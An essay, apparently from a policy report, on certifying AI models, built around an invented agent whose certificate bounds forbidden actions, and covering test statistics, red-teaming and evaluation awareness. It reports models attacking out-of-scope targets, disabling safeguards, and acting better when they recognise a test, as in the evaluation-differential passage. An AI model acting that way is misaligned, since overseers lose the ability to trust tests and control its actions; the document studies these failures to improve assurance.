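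The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so the agencies should oversee private auditors instead of testing models themselves. But the government would still supervise the clearinghouse, so political pressure could affect which auditors it accredits. The clearinghouse would need public rules for accreditation and random assignment to limit this danger.

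Even independent auditors may not know what to test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system. CDT thinks New York's hiring law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A broader scope also has drawbacks. Audits under the Digital Services Act cover dozens of duties, and the public learns very little from their overall results. A scheme owner should therefore publish a separate result for each risk.

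### Old failures the new schemes could repeat

The FAS clearinghouse is still only a proposal. The other schemes in this table already exist or have a legal basis.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | What outsiders see | Earlier failure it could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's IVOs and register | The developer | Auditors' details and methods, not their findings | Firms pick lenient assessors, as with card-security scans |
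| Illinois audits | The developer | Results, under the Act's publication rules | The audited company defines its own duties, as Facebook did |
| White House accord | The developer | The promise itself, while reports go to the board | Nobody re-checks the auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform |
| EU rules for most high-risk systems | Nobody, since developers assess themselves | A database entry | False declarations pass, as in GAO's test of Energy Star |
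| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission, if it decides to investigate | A summary of the training data | The regulator rarely uses its powers, as in New York City |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer | The certificate and its scope | Buyers mistake a good process for a safe product, the risk in Pre-Cert |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor | The certificate | Products behave well only in tests, as alleged of eClinicalWorks |
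| AI Verify | Nobody, since companies test themselves | Whatever the company publishes | Buyers mistake a self-test for approval, a risk with Malta's lowest level |
| FAS clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Depends on the final design | Too few developers take part, as in Malta |

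## Writing a certificate for an AI model: a worked example

No major scheme certifies a general-purpose model, but an assessor could write a narrow certificate for one today. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, sells an AI agent called Heron that maintains other firms' software. An insurer wants to use Heron on its internal systems but fears the agent will take drastic actions without asking, such as deleting stored data, using a password it happens to find, or switching off monitoring. The certificate calls these "forbidden actions".

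| Field | What the certificate states | Past failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In tests on ordinary maintenance tasks, Heron takes a forbidden action less than 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence. The claim does not cover people who try to make Heron misbehave. | Windows 2000's certificate assumed a non-hostile setting that few buyers had |
| Boundary | Heron 3.1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), standing instructions, tools, filters and fallback model. Permitted use: maintenance requested by a customer's own staff. | The certified part of some encrypted USB drives left out the program that checked the password |
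| Access | Four weeks of use through Larkfield's servers, with Heron's reasoning visible and its filters on or off as the assessor chooses | Two of Microsoft's assessors reportedly could not get the evidence they needed |
| Tests | 6,250 unpublished tasks, drawn from customers' past work after Larkfield froze the version. 400 hours of open-ended attacks, reported separately. | eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in the 16 drug codes that the test used |
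| Assessor | The scheme owner picks a qualified laboratory at random and pays it from a common pool. A second laboratory repeats a tenth of the tasks. | Plants in Gujarat chose and paid auditors who passed them falsely |
| Publication | The number of tasks and failures, any disputed cases, and whatever the assessor could not examine. Larkfield may correct facts but not edit conclusions. | Buyers who saw one SOC 2 report at a time could not spot boilerplate |
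| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as Larkfield changes anything inside the boundary without a retest | Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating its safety assessment |
| Withdrawal | If customers get a different version from the tested one, if Larkfield hid evidence, or if monthly checks of real tasks find a failure rate above 0.1%. New sales stop first, and customers have 30 days to switch. | Someone rigged a Hot Lotto machine after its audit, and FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because agencies already relied on it |

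### Why the claim is so narrow

A model's failure rate depends heavily on the task. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out. All three of Astra's rates measure broadly similar behaviour, so a certificate that promised "safe behaviour" could have cited whichever one suited the developer.

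The boundary needs the same care, because the weights are only part of what customers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how, when an earlier version launched in June, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics, so an assessor who tested Fable on those topics would partly have been measuring Opus.

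*Frontier AI Auditing* warns of two related mistakes. In "configuration drift", the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter, and the audit no longer describes the system in use. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines a developer's best-behaved product and readers assume the result applies to the rest. To prevent this, Heron's certificate should state that it covers no other Larkfield model.

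### How many tests are enough

If Heron fails each task with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a new operation. It works well when *n* is above 30. For Heron, 3,000 clean tasks would support a claim that the rate of forbidden actions is below 0.1%. If customers gave Heron a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 forbidden actions daily. A claim of less than one a day would need three million clean tasks.

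Readers can make this calculation only if they know *n*. A score of 0% means a failure rate below 10% after 30 tests and below 0.1% after 3,000. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that for one internal benchmark the Astra system card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

The bound also depends on what share of failures the assessor detects. If the software that grades Heron's work catches only 80% of forbidden actions, 3,000 tasks with no detected failures support a bound of 0.125%, and the assessor needs 3,750 such tasks to reach 0.1%. The laboratory can estimate the software's detection rate by planting known failures among the records it grades.

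A claim of this kind does not require a perfect score. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, letting Astra take the next step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions (0.063% of tasks), such as disabling a safeguard. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.083%, so the result would support a claim of "below 0.1%" if the monitor caught nearly all such actions. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so Larkfield could not use this figure for Heron even if it built Heron on Astra.

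A 0.1% chance of disaster is far too high, and testing cannot show that the chance is much lower. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a flight system that should fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

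They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

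An AI developer can run many more copies of its product than an aircraft maker can, but testing can still take too long. To show that Heron causes a disaster less than once in a billion tasks, Larkfield would need three billion tasks without one. If each task took an hour, 100,000 copies working around the clock would need more than three years, and Larkfield would have replaced the model several times by then. Any failure that led Larkfield to retrain Heron would set the count back to zero, because the retrained model is a new one.

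### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and that future tasks resemble them. Careless sampling can break the first assumption. If the assessor writes 30 tasks and runs each 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 30 independent tests, in which case the bound rises to almost 10%.

An attacker breaks both assumptions by choosing the tasks. Someone making 1,000 random attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for that request may be close to 100% even though the average over ordinary tasks has hardly changed. A random test of 3,000 tasks would almost certainly miss a weakness that affects one request in ten million.

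OpenAI's system card separates the two kinds of test. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. In the other, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. The second result is more informative about attackers, but it applies only to those attackers and that number of attempts. Heron's certificate therefore describes what the team tried and found in the 400 hours of attacks and gives no failure rate.

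### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they studied.

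A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is growing evidence that it can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 the chance to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. When the instructions added that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial setting, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to attribute to chance.

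Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenges were simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. A model may be harmless in real use if it attacks a target only when it correctly believes the target is fake. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers raised or lowered a model's awareness of being tested and found that the effects varied in size and direction.

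Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, show what this can do to a safety claim. They define the differential as

*ED* = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

where *P*ₜ is the rate of some behaviour in tests and *P*ᵤ the rate in use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If the model suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points when it recognises a test, then *ED* is −0.20 and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The test result appears to support the claim, yet the claim is false. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

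Assessors already face this problem. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Part of an assessor's job is to tell a developer's customers when a good result means little.

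Replaying real work reduces the problem of test awareness. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, well below Apollo's figures, although its predecessor's rate was only 2.8%. In cases where neither model showed any awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for its predecessor. So awareness that the models put into words does not explain Astra's improvement.

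For Heron, the assessor should replay customers' past tasks and discard any in which the reasoning shows that Heron suspected a test. If that happens in 40% of tasks, the laboratory has to run 6,250 to keep the 3,750 stated in the certificate. This won't remove every task in which Heron suspected a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues describe the awareness a model expresses as a lower bound on its actual awareness. The tasks that tempt Heron to do something forbidden may also look most like tests, so discarding them could remove the most informative cases.

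Tools that look inside the model can reveal some of what its reasoning leaves out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators used such tools on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, which readers need to know to correct the results.

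To address the remaining doubt, Heron's certificate requires a laboratory to review 3,750 randomly chosen real customer tasks each month, with the customers' permission. If Heron behaves well only in tests, these reviews should show it. Customers in the first month bear the risk before any review, so they should keep backups and require a person to approve any deletion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of evaluation awareness measured. The certificate should therefore state that the assessor looked for such awareness only in Heron's written reasoning.

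### Four grades of access

How much an assessor can conclude also depends on what the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at the audit research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several versions through the developer's servers, with visible reasoning and filters on or off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
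| 2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, computing records, full safety arguments and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
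| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose. As of January 2026, it listed level 1 as achievable and level 2 as expected by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if developers and others invested heavily. As with the Common Criteria, a higher level does not mean a safer company.

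Current practice is mostly near the bottom of this scale. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for its assessment. It also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Apollo had three days with Astra. Both assessments focused on particular risks, and neither organisation presented its work as a certificate.

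METR's next assessment, of Mythos 5.2, illustrates two other fields in Heron's certificate. METR tested an early snapshot of the model, so a certificate would have needed proof that the released version behaved the same way. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final wording. METR (2026) disclosed both facts. Letting a developer catch errors is sensible, but a certifier should keep control of its own conclusions.

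Heron's certificate is at level 1, with one feature from level 2. The assessor records how Heron 3.1 typically answers a set of questions, then puts the same questions to the version that customers use and compares the two sets of answers statistically. This would catch a careless substitution but not a company determined to deceive the assessor.

### Three objections

A reasonable objection to this kind of certification is that models change too fast. Anthropic released version 5 of Fable in June 2026, version 5.1 after 84 days and version 5.2 after another 69. If an assessor started on release day and took a month, the certificate would be current for between five and eight weeks. But most of Heron's tests are automatic, and a laboratory could rerun them in a day or two whenever Larkfield changes an instruction or a filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking the things that change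 fastest most often, with yearly reviews of management, a new assessment for each release and constant monitoring of the system in use. A cautious buyer can also stay on a certified version for as long as the developer offers it.

The objection does hold for the 400 hours of attacks, which skilled people cannot repeat every week. If Larkfield retrains Heron, the certifier should remove the attack results from the certificate until a team has attacked the retrained model. Evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A certifier should reopen Heron's certificate if a similar model fails in a way that Heron's tests did not cover.

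Another objection is that a certificate misleads more than it informs. Buyers have misread certificates for decades, and many will see the word "certified" and never read the sentence about attackers. This objection is probably decisive for consumers, so Larkfield should not be allowed to put a badge on its website. The objection is weaker for a company's security staff, who would otherwise have to rely on Larkfield's announcements, which might advertise a rate of 0% without mentioning a test with worse results.

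A scheme owner can test whether the certificate misleads buyers. It could give 200 buyers the certificate and another 200 only the results, then ask both groups how many forbidden actions to expect in a million tasks and whether Heron is safe from attackers. If the buyers with the certificate are more often overconfident, the owner should rewrite it, and abandon it if rewriting does not help. A good first change would be to print "up to 1,000 forbidden actions per million tasks" at the top.

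The most serious objection is that the science is too immature to certify anything except a developer's process. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings. But process certificates rest on weak science too, since nobody in Pre-Cert showed that good processes lead to safe products. Counting forbidden actions in a random sample of tasks needs only ordinary statistics and a reliable way to recognise the actions. The objection holds for larger claims, such as that a model has good intentions.

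### Which claims an assessor could sign

| Claim about Heron or Larkfield | Could an assessor sign it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can break into a certain kind of system | Yes, after seeing it happen | One success proves the ability |
| Larkfield followed its own release rules for Heron 3.1 | Yes, with level 2 access | The assessor can check records and interview staff |
| Heron takes forbidden actions in under 0.1% of ordinary tasks | Yes for the tests; for real use, only after checks of real tasks | Heron may behave differently when it recognises a test |
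| A named team attacked Heron for 400 hours and failed | Yes, as a record of what the team tried | A better team might succeed the next day |
| Heron cannot help with a serious cyberattack | No | The assessor may have lacked skill, or Heron may have underperformed |
| Larkfield has no undisclosed, more dangerous model | No | This needs at least level 3 access |
| Heron causes a disaster less than once in a billion tasks | No | Nobody can run enough realistic tests |
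| Heron has no hidden harmful aims | No | A model with such aims might also behave well in tests |

Vishwarupe and colleagues explain part of this pattern. A claim that a model can do something holds even if the model recognizes that it is being tested, because the assessor has seen it happen. The same awareness weakens a claim about how often the model misbehaves, and a claim that it rarely deceives anyone may be the opposite of the truth. An assessor can therefore be more confident in certifying that a model is dangerous than in certifying that it is safe.

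For the larger claims, an assessor could still examine the developer's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into numbered claims, including one that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. With enough access, an assessor could confirm that the experiments behind this claim took place, repeat some of them and identify weak steps in the argument. Certifying the claim itself would be premature, because the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.
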